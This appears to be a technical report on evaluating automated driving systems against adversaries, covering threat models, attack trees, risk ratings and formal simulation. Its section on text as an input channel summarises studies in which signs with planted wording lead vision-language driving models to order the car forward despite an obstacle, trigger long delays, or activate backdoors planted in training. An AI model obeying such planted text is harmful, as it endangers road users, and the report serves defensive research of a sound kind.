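# Evaluating the assurance of automated driving systems under adversarial conditions

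## What does it mean to assure an automated driving system against an adversary?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, on a sustained basis and within stated conditions. An adversary is someone who deliberately tries to make that system behave unsafely or uselessly, for instance by altering a road sign, spoofing a satellite signal or driving so as to provoke a bad manoeuvre. Assurance against an adversary is justified confidence that the vehicle will stay safe whatever the adversary does within stated limits. The limits are necessary because no vehicle is safe from someone who can do anything to it.

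### The driving loop

This report follows the definition of an ADS in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Under that definition, the driving task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. The stated conditions, such as a set of roads, kinds of weather or hours of the day, are called the operational design domain.

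Engineers usually divide automated driving into stages that run in a loop many times a second. Sensing turns camera images, radar echoes and LiDAR laser reflections into a list of objects. Localisation places the vehicle on a map, often using satellite positioning. Prediction estimates where other road users will be a few seconds from now, planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking. The vehicle moves, the sensors record a changed scene, and the loop starts again. Some newer designs, known as end-to-end driving, replace several of these stages with a single neural network that goes from sensor data to a path.

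An error early in the loop affects every later stage, which is why so many attacks target sensing. But later stages can also compensate for an error. If a detector misses a sign in a few frames after the planner has begun to brake, the car still stops. Evaluating the detector alone therefore cannot establish whether the car is safe.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for features at Levels 3 to 5. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The human driver is responsible for this at Level 3, and the ADS is responsible at Levels 4 and 5 (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022).

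### An altered stop sign

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a stop sign. Someone has altered the face of the sign, and perhaps tilted it a little, so that a human driver can still read it easily but the car's camera-based detector misses it or reports it with low confidence. If the detector recovers too late, the planner does not brake in time and the car enters the junction.

Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, worked through this case with PARAPET, their tool for combining probabilistic models with simulation. They gave the car a protection, a mechanism to detect an attack or limit its effect. It compares the outputs of two different object detectors, the car's satellite position and a map of where stop signs should be, and raises an alert when the pattern of agreement looks wrong.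 Their adversary cannot get into the car's computers or change the sign's octagonal shape, and must keep the alteration modest because people notice a conspicuous one.

### Rare events and chosen ones

Automated vehicles can encounter unexpected situations even when no adversary is involved. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) recounts that when Volvo began testing its automated driving systems in Australia in 2017, a system that its engineers had trained on deer and elk could not handle the movements of kangaroos. The problem was foreseeable from local collision records, since kangaroos account for about 90% of collisions between vehicles and animals in Australia.

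No such record exists for the altered stop sign. An adversary, unlike a kangaroo, chooses a disturbance because it defeats the software. The adversary can then reuse it at another junction, and can change it once the manufacturer has installed a protection.

Let *p(x)* be the frequency with which a disturbance *x* occurs when a car approaches a junction, and let *v(x)* be the chance that the car then does something unsafe. The chance of an unsafe outcome on any one approach is the sum of *p(x)* × *v(x)* over all disturbances. For fog, glare and animals, engineers can estimate *p* from records and then work on reducing *v*. This doesn't change *p*, because these disturbances don't respond to improvements in the car. With an adversary, *p* depends on *v*, because the adversary switches to disturbances that still cause unsafe behaviour.

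Suppose weather and dirt produce a certain combination of stains and tilt on one sign in a million, and that combination always defeats the detector. Averaged over all signs, it adds one in a million to the risk, so an engineer might reasonably give it the lowest priority. But if someone discovers the combination and reproduces it on a sign at a busy junction, every car with that detector will face it there until somebody cleans the sign. Molina-Markham and colleagues also conclude that once an adversary has found an effective disturbance, it can no longer be treated as a rare corner case. This is hard to reconcile with the habit of ranking hazards by likelihood. The EU rules, for example, illustrate their "critical scenarios" with unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability, a description that fits a freak storm much better than a deliberate attack.

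Likelihood still matters, because attacks take money, skill and time, and the attacker risks getting caught. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, lists effectiveness, repeatability, low cost and stealth as the key measures of a physical attack. A tester can investigate at least some of these factors before any attack happens on a road. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose measuring how hard it is for an adversary to find a disturbance that works. Their estimate assumes that the adversary searches much as the tester does, so a cleverer adversary could find one more easily than estimated.

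### Safety, security and assurance

Safety, as regulators use the word, is the absence of unreasonable risk. The EU rules call a risk unreasonable when it is higher overall, for occupants and other road users, than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The first global rules for ADS, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). (UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the UN Regulation on ADS, so that regulation cannot bind anyone before late January 2027.)

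The EU rules further divide safety into functional and operational safety. Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise when every part is in working order, such as a missed detection, low sun in the camera, or reasonably foreseeable misuse by occupants and other road users.

Security deals with deliberate acts and covers more than physical injury. Cobos Yelavives, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, in *Cybersecurity Assurance Challenges for Future Connected and Automated Vehicles*, include threats to users' privacy and to the finances of users and operators, as well as threats to life. For example, a thief who copies a car's location history breaches its security without affecting how it drives. A worn brake pad is a safety problem but not a security problem, because the wear isn't deliberate.

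The altered stop sign belongs to both safety and security, and that overlap has been part of the problem. No part of the car has failed, and nobody has hacked into it. The case could fall under operational safety, since the definition mentions missed detections and disturbances from infrastructure, but whether sabotage counts as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is open to argument. Safety and security specialists have also not always worked together. Shostack + Friends' *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, a commentary on a white paper from a dozen manufacturers and suppliers, describes the industry's safety disciplines as strongly developed cultures that generally do not consider cybersecurity problems, and interprets the white paper as the security specialists' argument for being included.

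Researchers and rule-makers have since brought safety and security closer together. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) discusses the robotaxi company Cruise's accidents alongside attacks on perception and object tracking and ordinary software exploits that give an intruder privileges in the vehicle's code. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new UN rules call for cybersecurity capabilities and safeguards against foreseeable misuse in the same framework.

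Assurance concerns what people are entitled to believe about a vehicle. A vehicle might resist every altered road sign in the country and so be safe, but if its manufacturer has no good grounds for saying so, nobody has assurance. The grounds usually go into an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim.

### Why a fixed test set can mislead

Testers usually compare two vehicles by giving both the same tests. Under adversarial conditions this can be badly misleading, as the stop-sign study shows. Molina-Markham and colleagues compared their protection with a trivial one that never raises an alert. The two protections scored differently across the whole range of disturbances, but similarly on a subset of them. A tester who had used that subset as the standard test would have found the protection no better than doing nothing.

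Fixed tests can also overrate a protection. Protection A may beat protection B on these tests even though an adversary, who can search beyond them, needs less effort to find new disturbances against A than against B. Enlarging the test set helps only to a limited extent. Guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems already asks for complete test data, which is hard enough to achieve for ordinary traffic, and the adversary's options multiply the cases to cover.

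More recent work on end-to-end driving shows that a planner's apparent robustness can depend heavily on which attacks the tester includes. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several planners against adversarial patches, which are patterns that someone could print and place in a real scene. GTRS-AUG, a planner whose image encoder was hardened through varied training images, held up best, with a 10.2% drop in performance. For another planner, DiffusionDrive, patches raised the rate at which planned paths left an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. But GTRS-AUG remained highly vulnerable when its camera images were altered digitally, so the patch results alone would have overstated its robustness. Whether that vulnerability matters for a given vehicle depends on whether the adversary can reach the image data inside the car, which the test scores don't show.

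An adversary may also study a system's protections and adapt to them. *AD²* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks that inject false signals into a car's cameras, tests the effect of such attacks in closed loop, where each reaction of the simulated car changes what its cameras record next. This is more demanding than scoring single images and, the paper notes, still rare in research on attacks. Disturbing only some of the camera frames was enough to degrade the driving significantly. But the study assumes attackers who know nothing about the detector. It argues that adapting to the detector would take very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which are difficult to produce amid real interference. That may well be right, but the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

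Fixed tests remain useful for checking that a software update has not reopened an old weakness. They show that particular known attacks fail, but not that an adversary who can try other attacks would fail.

### MITRE's statement of the problem

Andres Molina-Markham, a cybersecurity researcher at the American not-for-profit research organisation MITRE, described the problem in general terms at a robot security conference in December 2020. By then researchers had shown that attacks were feasible on camera-based and LiDAR-based object detectors and on satellite positioning. According to the summary in MITRE's *Evaluating Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, he pointed out that long before fully autonomous vehicles became common, manufacturers were adding autonomous features whose performance in adversarial scenarios was unknown.

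He asked for a formal framework for specifying models, meaning a notation exact enough to settle which attacks, vehicles and outcomes a claim covers. He also asked for a computing approach to turn those models into evaluation tools, so that a description of the altered sign and the approaching car becomes a program that can search for a dangerous alteration or estimate its chance of success. He added in a panel discussion that some of the difficulty is familiar security work, such as access control, but that vehicles also share the road with other agents, some of them hostile, which calls for methods that account for competing agents.

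Molina-Markham also warned that evaluating one protection is hard and that evaluating several together, against several threats, is harder still. Excluding the cases with no protections or no threats, three protections can be combined in seven ways and four threats in fifteen, which makes 105 pairings. Varying conditions such as the weather adds more cases. The protections also depend on one another's inputs. In the stop-sign case, the map is a useful check only while the car knows where it is, so an adversary who can also falsify the satellite position may weaken a protection that seemed sound against altered signs alone.

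The formal framework has to contain five parts. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, hold that any formal analysis must begin with models of the system, its environment and its specification, which states what the system ought to do. Molina-Markham and colleagues add precise statements about the threat and the protection.

| Part | What the evaluator must state | In the stop-sign example |
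|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Goal, knowledge, access and limits | Wants the car to miss the sign; can alter its face and tilt, but not its shape or the car's software |
| System | How the ADS gets from sensor data to motion | Camera, object detector, planner and brakes |
| Environment | Roads, weather and other road users | The junction, the light and the traffic |
| Safety property | A condition that a program can judge true or false | The car stops before it enters the junction |
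| Protection | What the mechanism checks, and what follows an alert | Compares two detectors, position and map; an alert starts the move to a minimal risk condition |

The safety property is harder to assess than it looks. An adversary who cannot make the car run the sign may instead try to make it stop where it should not, and a protection that responds to every doubt with an emergency halt would make that easy. Experts disagree about whether such a halt counts as reaching a minimal risk condition. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society gives the example of a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer and stops in a live traffic lane because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The essay classes this as a failure of the ADS, even though it may be the best the damaged system can do, because the rest of the vehicle could have reached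 the shoulder. By contrast, drafting notes for the UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, list stopping in lane among the possible end states. An evaluator who accepts any standstill as safe will pass protections that a stricter evaluator would fail on identical recordings.

Practitioners consulted for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) agreed that companies use different criteria for security testing, which makes it hard to compare the security of their systems objectively.

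## What must a threat model state?

A threat model specifies an adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Readers need this information to interpret an attack's success rate.

Security engineers often start from a ready-made list of threats. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) surveys the common ones. Microsoft's STRIDE, for example, has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE helps an engineer remember to consider tampering, but it doesn't specify how much tampering a car should withstand. To settle that, a threat model must state the adversary's goal, knowledge, access, budget, timing and conspicuousness.

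### The entries

The goal is the outcome that counts as success for the adversary, such as a collision, a broken traffic rule or a needless stop. Evaluators who look only for collisions may miss an easier attack. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) expect disrupting the system to get easier as vehicles automate more of the driving, though forcing a particular misreading may remain difficult.

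An adversary's knowledge of the model ranges from white box to black box. A white-box adversary has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to an image will do the most damage, while a black-box adversary can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. But the label "black box" covers attackers with very different knowledge. The attacker in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study of deceptive signs, knows the developer's standing instructions to the model and may see the scores behind its answers. The attacker in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) has access to neither and can observe only the robot's outward behaviour, such as how long it takes to respond.

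Access is where the adversary can intervene: the physical scene, a sensor's signal, the vehicle's internal network, or another vehicle on the road. An adversary with another vehicle needs extra limits, because a driver free to ram the car can always cause a collision. The search tool ACERO, for instance, constrains its adversarial driver. Listing what the adversary cannot do also helps. Han and colleagues rule out malware in the robot, changes to the model's weights or training data, tampering with sensors, and attacks on the network connection.

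A threat model must state the adversary's budget, which covers money, equipment, time and the number of attempts. It must also state whether the adversary has to commit to an attack before the car arrives or can still act as it approaches. Burbano and colleagues also allow for a removable display, which the attacker can wipe after the attack to destroy the evidence.

How conspicuous an attack is depends on who is looking. The digital attacks in *Off the Rails* exist only inside the car, so nobody at the roadside would see them, and the altered camera images look nearly identical to the originals. The signs in *CHAI* are in plain view, but they also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so an English-speaking passer-by might notice a sign without understanding it.

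The threat model below is filled in for the altered stop sign. The goal, access and conspicuousness come from Molina-Markham and colleagues' study, and the other values are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|
| Goal | The car enters the junction without stopping |
| Knowledge | Black box: the adversary can run the same make of detector but cannot see its parameters |
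| Access | The face and tilt of one sign, but not its shape or the car's software |
| Budget | One person, one week, cheap materials and 200 trial images |
| Timing | The alteration is in place before the car arrives and then stays fixed |
| Conspicuousness | A human driver can still read the sign, and nobody thinks it worth reporting |

### A set, a distribution or a player

A program needs these entries in mathematical form. One option is a set *X* of allowed disturbances. The evaluator then claims that *v(x)* = 0 for every *x* in *X*, where *v(x)* is again the chance that disturbance *x* makes the car do something unsafe. A single counterexample disproves the claim, but to prove it the evaluator must check every member of *X* or have a mathematical proof that covers them all.

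Evaluators can rarely check every attack that a threat model allows. PARAPET describes an altered stop sign with five parameters. In their driving tests, Burbano and colleagues describe a deceptive sign by its wording, background colour and letter colour. With 256 levels each of red, green and blue, the two colours alone allow about 280 trillion combinations.

A threat model can instead state a probability distribution *p(x)* over the disturbances, from which the evaluator can estimate the chance of an unsafe outcome. This makes sense when it is unclear who will cause the disturbances, for example if most altered signs are the work of vandals who know nothing about detectors. But an adversary who can test alterations beforehand will succeed more often than estimated. If a random alteration works 5% of the time, someone who tries 50 independent ones has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding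 at least one that works.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text commands to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models with odd capitals, scrambled words and stray characters. On recorded scenes, they tried many corruptions and counted a success if any of them worked. In closed-loop simulation, they applied one random corruption at each step, reasoning that a real attacker would have no time to search between steps. The results from recorded scenes therefore concern the worst corruption that a search could find, while the closed-loop results concern random ones, so comparing them as if they described the same adversary would be a mistake.

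The adversary can also watch the vehicle and react. Its strategy then determines the next disturbance from everything observed so far, and the evaluator's claim has to hold for every strategy the threat model allows. Suppose a car passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability. A hostile driver who decides in advance to block the left succeeds half the time, while one who waits to see which way the car goes succeeds every time. Reacting helps only when the adversary can't predict the car or its surroundings, so if the car always went left, a driver who knew this could decide in advance and do just as well.

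An altered sign can't react, so a threat model can adequately describe it as a set of possible alterations. A set is also adequate for the attacker in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions. This attacker can change the instruction only before the robot starts, although the change affects every later action. A display that can change its message, or another vehicle, can react, so the threat model must treat it as a player. Some safety proofs treat driving as a game against such a player. They give the strongest conclusions, but only if the player has limits, because no car is safe against an opponent who may drive anywhere at any speed.

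### Attack trees

Many attacks combine several actions, perhaps through different kinds of access. An attack tree breaks the adversary's goal into smaller goals until it reaches basic actions. An OR node needs any one of its branches to succeed, an AND node needs all of them, and a SAND node (sequential AND) needs all of them in order. Here is a small tree for the stop sign, with invented costs in days of work:

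- The car runs the stop sign without raising an alert (AND)
  - The first detector misses the sign (OR)
    - Alter the sign: 2 days
    - Replace the camera images inside the car (SAND)
      - Get into the vehicle's network: 30 days
      - Then substitute the images: 5 days
  - The second detector misses the sign too: 6 days
  - The map check finds nothing wrong (OR)
    - Falsify the satellite position: 10 days
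    - Choose a junction where the map lacks the sign: 4 days

An analyst can find the attack that takes the least work by adding the days at AND and SAND nodes and taking the smallest number at OR nodes. Here, that gives 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 days. If the manufacturer protects the satellite signal so well that falsifying it takes 40 days, the minimum is still 12, because that attack doesn't involve the satellite signal. Correcting the map instead would raise the minimum to 18 days. Adding the days assumes that the tasks don't overlap. If the alteration that fools the first detector also fools the second, the total falls by six days.

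In *Formal Template-Based Generation of Attack–Defence Trees for Automated Security Analysis*, Bryans, Liew and colleagues (2023) add defences to attack trees and give an algorithm that determines whether the attack or the defence succeeds. They also point out that different analysts drawing trees by hand can produce considerably different trees for the same system. A missing branch is easy to overlook, and it may represent the attack that requires the fewest resources.

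### Threat rules

Software can generate the attack paths. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) use a tool called ThreatGet to do this in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*. Engineers first draw a diagram of the vehicle's components and the data that flows between them, and record properties such as whether a Wi-Fi interface requires authorisation.

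A security requirement usually has the form "every component *x* satisfies φ(*x*)". Its negation, "some component *x* does not satisfy φ(*x*)", is a threat rule. ThreatGet searches the diagram for components that match the rule. A match is a witness, a specific part of the design that shows the weakness exists.

Rules can also describe a chain of weaknesses. In the paper's example, a control unit receives data from a Wi-Fi interface, a LiDAR sensor and a satellite receiver. One rule matches a Wi-Fi interface without authorisation that leads to a control unit that doesn't authenticate commands or protect their integrity. An attacker could then join the open network and inject braking commands, and a car behind might hit the vehicle. The full tree for this control unit contains five paths. Three start from weaknesses in the Wi-Fi, and two combine a weakly protected sensor with a control unit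 that doesn't check its inputs. But ThreatGet ignores the order of the steps, so SAND and AND nodes become the same rule.

A rule can check only what the engineers have recorded in the diagram. The LiDAR rule checks whether the vehicle has more than one LiDAR sensor, but no property in the diagram could show that two camera-based detectors will misread the same altered sign. An empty list of matches therefore means only that the design contains none of the weaknesses described in the rules. Bryans and colleagues also note that there has been little validation of how effective and complete ThreatGet's trees are.

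In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022), Dantas, Barner and colleagues base their search for attack paths on a safety analysis. They modelled Apollo, an open-source driving system with more than 500,000 lines of code, and identified four hazards and 21 ways those hazards could arise. Their adversary is either an outsider who exploits sensors and wireless interfaces or an insider who intercepts messages between software components. Their program found 246 attack paths, which are too many to treat as equally urgent. The method ensures that the security analysis covers every cause of danger that the safety analysis identified, but it can't find causes that the safety analysis missed.

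### Feasibility ratings under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment. Analysts identify what is worth protecting, describe the damage an attack on it could cause, and rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then trace the attack paths and rate the feasibility of each. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

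The standard leaves the choice of rating method open. One option comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rank security flaws. It calculates exploitability as

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

where *V* reflects how close the attacker has to get, *C* how complex the attack is, *P* what privileges it requires and *U* whether a user has to do something. For the Wi-Fi attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84, which counts as medium feasibility.

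The formula suits software better than road signs. CVSS sets *V* to 0.20 when an attacker must physically handle the vulnerable component. An analyst who puts the altered stop sign in this class and keeps the other three numbers gets 0.91. That is less than a third of the score for the Wi-Fi attack, even though altering a sign takes no hacking. Another analyst might choose a higher value because nobody has touched the car. Neither score measures how often the alteration works, whether it works in rain or from another angle, or how many cars it affects. The standard also permits ratings of attack potential, which consider the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. These ratings come closer to the budget entry, but they are still expert judgements about an attack that usually nobody has tried.

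Ratings also go out of date. *ACTISM* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2024) proposes an eight-step method for revising them as new information arrives. Its example is a car's infotainment system, and its attack tree includes altered road signs as well as software attacks. After security researchers disclosed a way to jailbreak Tesla's infotainment system, Huang and colleagues reassessed the threat of someone reverse-engineering the firmware. Its feasibility score rose from 3.9 (low) to 6.4 (medium), its impact from low to high, and its overall risk from medium to high. The ratings rose without any change to the cars, partly because a working demonstration now existed and partly because of a better understanding of what an intruder could do.

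However, their risk calculation mistakenly counts damage to the system twice, once in the feasibility score, which is a full CVSS score, and again in the risk matrix. The feasibility of flooding the car's central gateway with invalid data is also medium in one table and high in another, which changes the risk from high to extreme in their matrix. All 16 practitioners in their survey rated the method as relevant, but that is not evidence that the method's ratings predict which attacks will succeed.

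### The dispute over realistic assumptions

Marchiori and colleagues argue that much of the research on attacks grants the adversary too much. They identify four common assumptions:

- Access to the model's parameters, which manufacturers guard closely.
- The ability to query the model, for which the attacker would need a copy of the vehicle's recognition software.
- Direct control of the digital input, which requires breaking into the vehicle's network first.
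- The ability to place something in the scene. They find this more realistic, but the attacker still has to know the car's route and cope with changing conditions.

Marchiori and colleagues rightly criticize the assumption that an attacker can control the model's input directly, since someone at the roadside cannot. Their argument that an attacker would not know the model's parameters is weaker, because it relies on secrecy. Employees leave, files leak, and an adversary can buy the car and study it. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system. An attacker can also develop a disturbance on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Marchiori and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such attacks are not optimal, and that simple changes to the input, made without any calculation on a model, often outperform them. That reply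 does not strengthen their argument much, because simple changes require even less knowledge of the model.

An evaluator can reasonably assume that the adversary knows a lot about the system but has only the access a real attacker could get. An adversary can discover a model's weakness once and publish it, but must reach each sign or car separately. A careful evaluator runs both white-box and black-box attacks. A protection that withstands a white-box adversary should in principle withstand a black-box one with the same access, but the calculations behind a white-box attack can fail for technical reasons where cruder trial and error succeeds.

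### Text as an input channel

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, such as a description of the scene or a choice of manoeuvre. These models can process text in images, so words in the scene may influence their output as instructions would. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports an average accuracy drop of 26% across 99 vision-language models on *SCAM*, a benchmark of misleading text in images.

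Burbano and colleagues tested this on DriveLM, a system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about camera images and then asks it for an action. They optimised the wording and colours of a sign on one group of images and tested it on another, and found that the wording mattered more than the colours. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the sign produced the action the attacker wanted in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, an open-weights model, the figures were 51% and 33%, so the sign had a much smaller effect.

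They then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle, 93% when it was to one side, and 4% when there was no sign. The experiment measured commands given in response to photographs, not collisions, and both models date from 2024. In one answer, GPT-4o identified a risk of collision but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

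Comparing two detectors may expose the error when one fails to recognise an altered stop sign. Comparison is less likely to help when a model follows instructions written on a hostile sign, because the model has read the sign correctly and a second model would probably read the same words. The access entry therefore has to cover any readable surface in view, including a poster or the back of a van.

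Older attacks are not a reliable guide to vision-language models used for driving. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that physical attacks on vision modules are hard to transfer to these models, and proposes camouflage patterns meant to work across different commands and model designs.

Attackers can also use text to pursue goals that older threat models leave out. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) targets the model's overall judgement of whether a scene is safe, rather than a single action. To cause delay, Han and colleagues searched for readable text that makes a model reason at length before it answers, and tested the results on 3,000 road images with three models. The strongest text made a model take 6.96 times as long, and a printed version 4.74 times. If a model normally took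 half a second to answer, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres in that time, but 48 metres at 6.96 times the delay. A correct answer may still come too late, so a test that scores only the content of answers would miss the attack. A separate emergency brake, or a tight limit on answer length, would reduce the danger.

Text can also reach a driving model through compromised cloud services and infotainment systems, manipulated voice commands and navigation apps (*RoboDriveVLM*, 2025). *ReasonBreak* tested corrupted commands that kept the instruction's meaning. In closed-loop simulation, they disturbed the car's path in up to 72% of attempts, meaning that the car strayed further from the reference path than it did with clean text, by more than a set threshold. This is not a crash rate, although collisions did increase. The model's stated reasoning and its path were only weakly correlated.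 The path sometimes changed a lot while the reasoning hardly changed, and monitoring the reasoning alone would miss those cases. Simple rule-based filtering of the text helped substantially.

An adversary might also act before the car is built. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with graffiti. Marchiori and colleagues excluded tampering with training data from their review, reasoning that manufacturers will have to produce and check their own datasets. That reasoning is weaker when a manufacturer builds its driving system on a general-purpose model that another company trained.

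## How are the vehicle, the traffic and safe behaviour described formally?

A threat model describes only the adversary. To determine what an attack causes, an evaluator has to describe the car, its surroundings and safe behaviour just as precisely.

### From equations to a black box

The most readable system models consist of a few equations. In a model of a car approaching a stop sign, *d* is the distance from the car's front bumper to the stop line, *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration. Then *d* decreases at the rate *v*, and *v* decreases at the rate *a*. Distance and speed change continuously, but the controller makes decisions only at separate moments. For example, it might check ten times a second whether the car has recognised the stop sign, and set *a* to 5 m/s² if it has and to 0 if it hasn't. Engineers call this mixture of continuous motion and discrete decisions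 a hybrid system.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models cars following one another in this way. The model allows the controller any choice within stated limits, so a conclusion about it covers every controller that respects them. The drawback is that it represents perception very simply. The stop-sign equations include only the moment when the car recognises the sign, without modelling a camera, and an altered sign causes harm by delaying that moment.

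A more detailed model divides the car into components, such as the detector and the planner, with declared inputs and outputs. Systems engineers often draw these models in SysML, a standard graphical language. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (Nolte and Maurer, 2025) proposes extending SysML with terms from automated driving. Safety engineers and AI specialists could then work from the same diagram and trace each requirement to the component that must meet it.

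Nolte and Maurer also point out that safety is an emergent property, so a car can be unsafe even though each of its parts has passed its own safety assessment. For example, a planner may rely on the detector to report signs at 40 m, while the detector has passed a test that required only 30 m. If engineers write these assumptions down as contracts between components, they can see the mismatch. But Nolte and Maurer acknowledge that modelling methods can't ensure completeness, so even a consistent diagram can leave something out.

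Sometimes the evaluator has only a program to run. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont and colleagues describe perception networks as large black boxes whose safety is very difficult, if not impossible, to verify. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) treats a complete driving system as a black box. Its toolchain gives Autoware, an open-source ADS, a starting point and a destination in a simulated town, and Autoware decides everything else. Running the real software avoids the risk that a simplified model of it is wrong. However, each run covers only one case. Autoware may also behave differently when a case is repeated, so Ito and Azumi ran their main comparison 50 times under each condition.

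Autoware has internal interfaces, and Ito and Azumi used one of them. They simulated a junction where buildings hide a vehicle that is about to run a red light. In half of the runs, they passed the positions of hidden road users to Autoware's object recognition module, as roadside sensors might. Collisions occurred in 39 of the 50 runs without these positions and in 20 of the 50 runs with them. The positions came from the simulator without delays, lost messages or sensor errors, so real roadside sensors would probably help less.

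A single end-to-end network may have no object list to which an evaluator could add a hidden vehicle. If the car runs a stop sign, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the network missed the sign or recognised it but planned the wrong action. The evaluator can measure where the car began to brake, but not how far away it was when it recognised the sign. The protection in the stop-sign study compares the outputs of two detectors, so it can't be used unless the manufacturer adds separate detectors. There are also no components to which separate contracts could apply. Some end-to-end models write out their reasoning, but the *ReasonBreak* experiments showed that it can't reliably supply this missing information. Evaluators can still test the whole car from outside by recording what it does.

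### Closed-loop traces

A trace is the recorded sequence of states from one run. At step *k*, let *s*ₖ be the state, which includes the positions and speeds of the car and the other road users. Each step of a simulation then has three parts:

- The sensors produce an observation *o*ₖ = *h*(*s*ₖ, *x*ₖ), where *x*ₖ is the adversary's disturbance.
- The ADS calculates a command *u*ₖ from the observations it has received so far.
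- The simulator calculates the next state, *s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *e*ₖ), where *e*ₖ stands for the actions of other road users and changes in the surroundings.

The trace is *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. An altered sign affects it through *x*ₖ, and a hostile driver through *e*ₖ.

Because the loop is closed, a car that slows down early gets more camera frames in which to recognise the sign. Evaluators can't observe this effect by replaying recorded images to a detector, because the next image doesn't depend on what the car would have done.

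A safety property can refer only to what the trace contains. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as the time together with every vehicle's position, speed and lane. That is enough to check an overtaking manoeuvre, but checking whether a protection raised an alert in time requires recording the alerts too. The interval between states also matters. If the trace records ten states a second, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between them, which is a large distance when checking whether it stopped before a line.

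### Traffic as a program with random choices

Placing cars on a road at random mostly produces unrealistic arrangements, such as cars that face sideways or overlap. The programming language Scenic (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) lets an evaluator specify the situations of interest and leave the rest to chance. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of objects, and over how road users behave over time.

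The program below, adapted from their examples, describes a badly parked car that pulls out as the tested car approaches. Text after a # is a comment. The program uses the 2020 syntax, which differs slightly from that of current versions.

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model      # roads, cars, standard behaviours

behavior PullOut(trigger):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait                            # stay parked until the tested car is near
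    do FollowLaneBehavior()             # then drive off along the lane

ego = Car                               # the tested car, somewhere on a road
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb    # a random point on the kerb within view
angle = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(5, 25) deg
Car left of spot by 0.3,                # parked 5 to 25 degrees askew
    facing angle relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut(Range(8, 20)) # pulls out at 8 to 20 m
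require eventually ego in intersection  # keep only runs that reach a junction
```

To run the program, Scenic first draws random values for the positions, the angle and the trigger distance. It rejects the scene and draws again if two objects overlap or the scene fails any other requirement. The simulation then runs in small steps. At each step, Scenic sends the actions of the road users it controls to the simulator, lets the simulator advance, and reads back the new state. The parked car's behaviour depends on that state, so the parked car can react to the tested car, as a hostile driver would. But the program describes only one of the strategies a hostile driver might use, with a random trigger distance.

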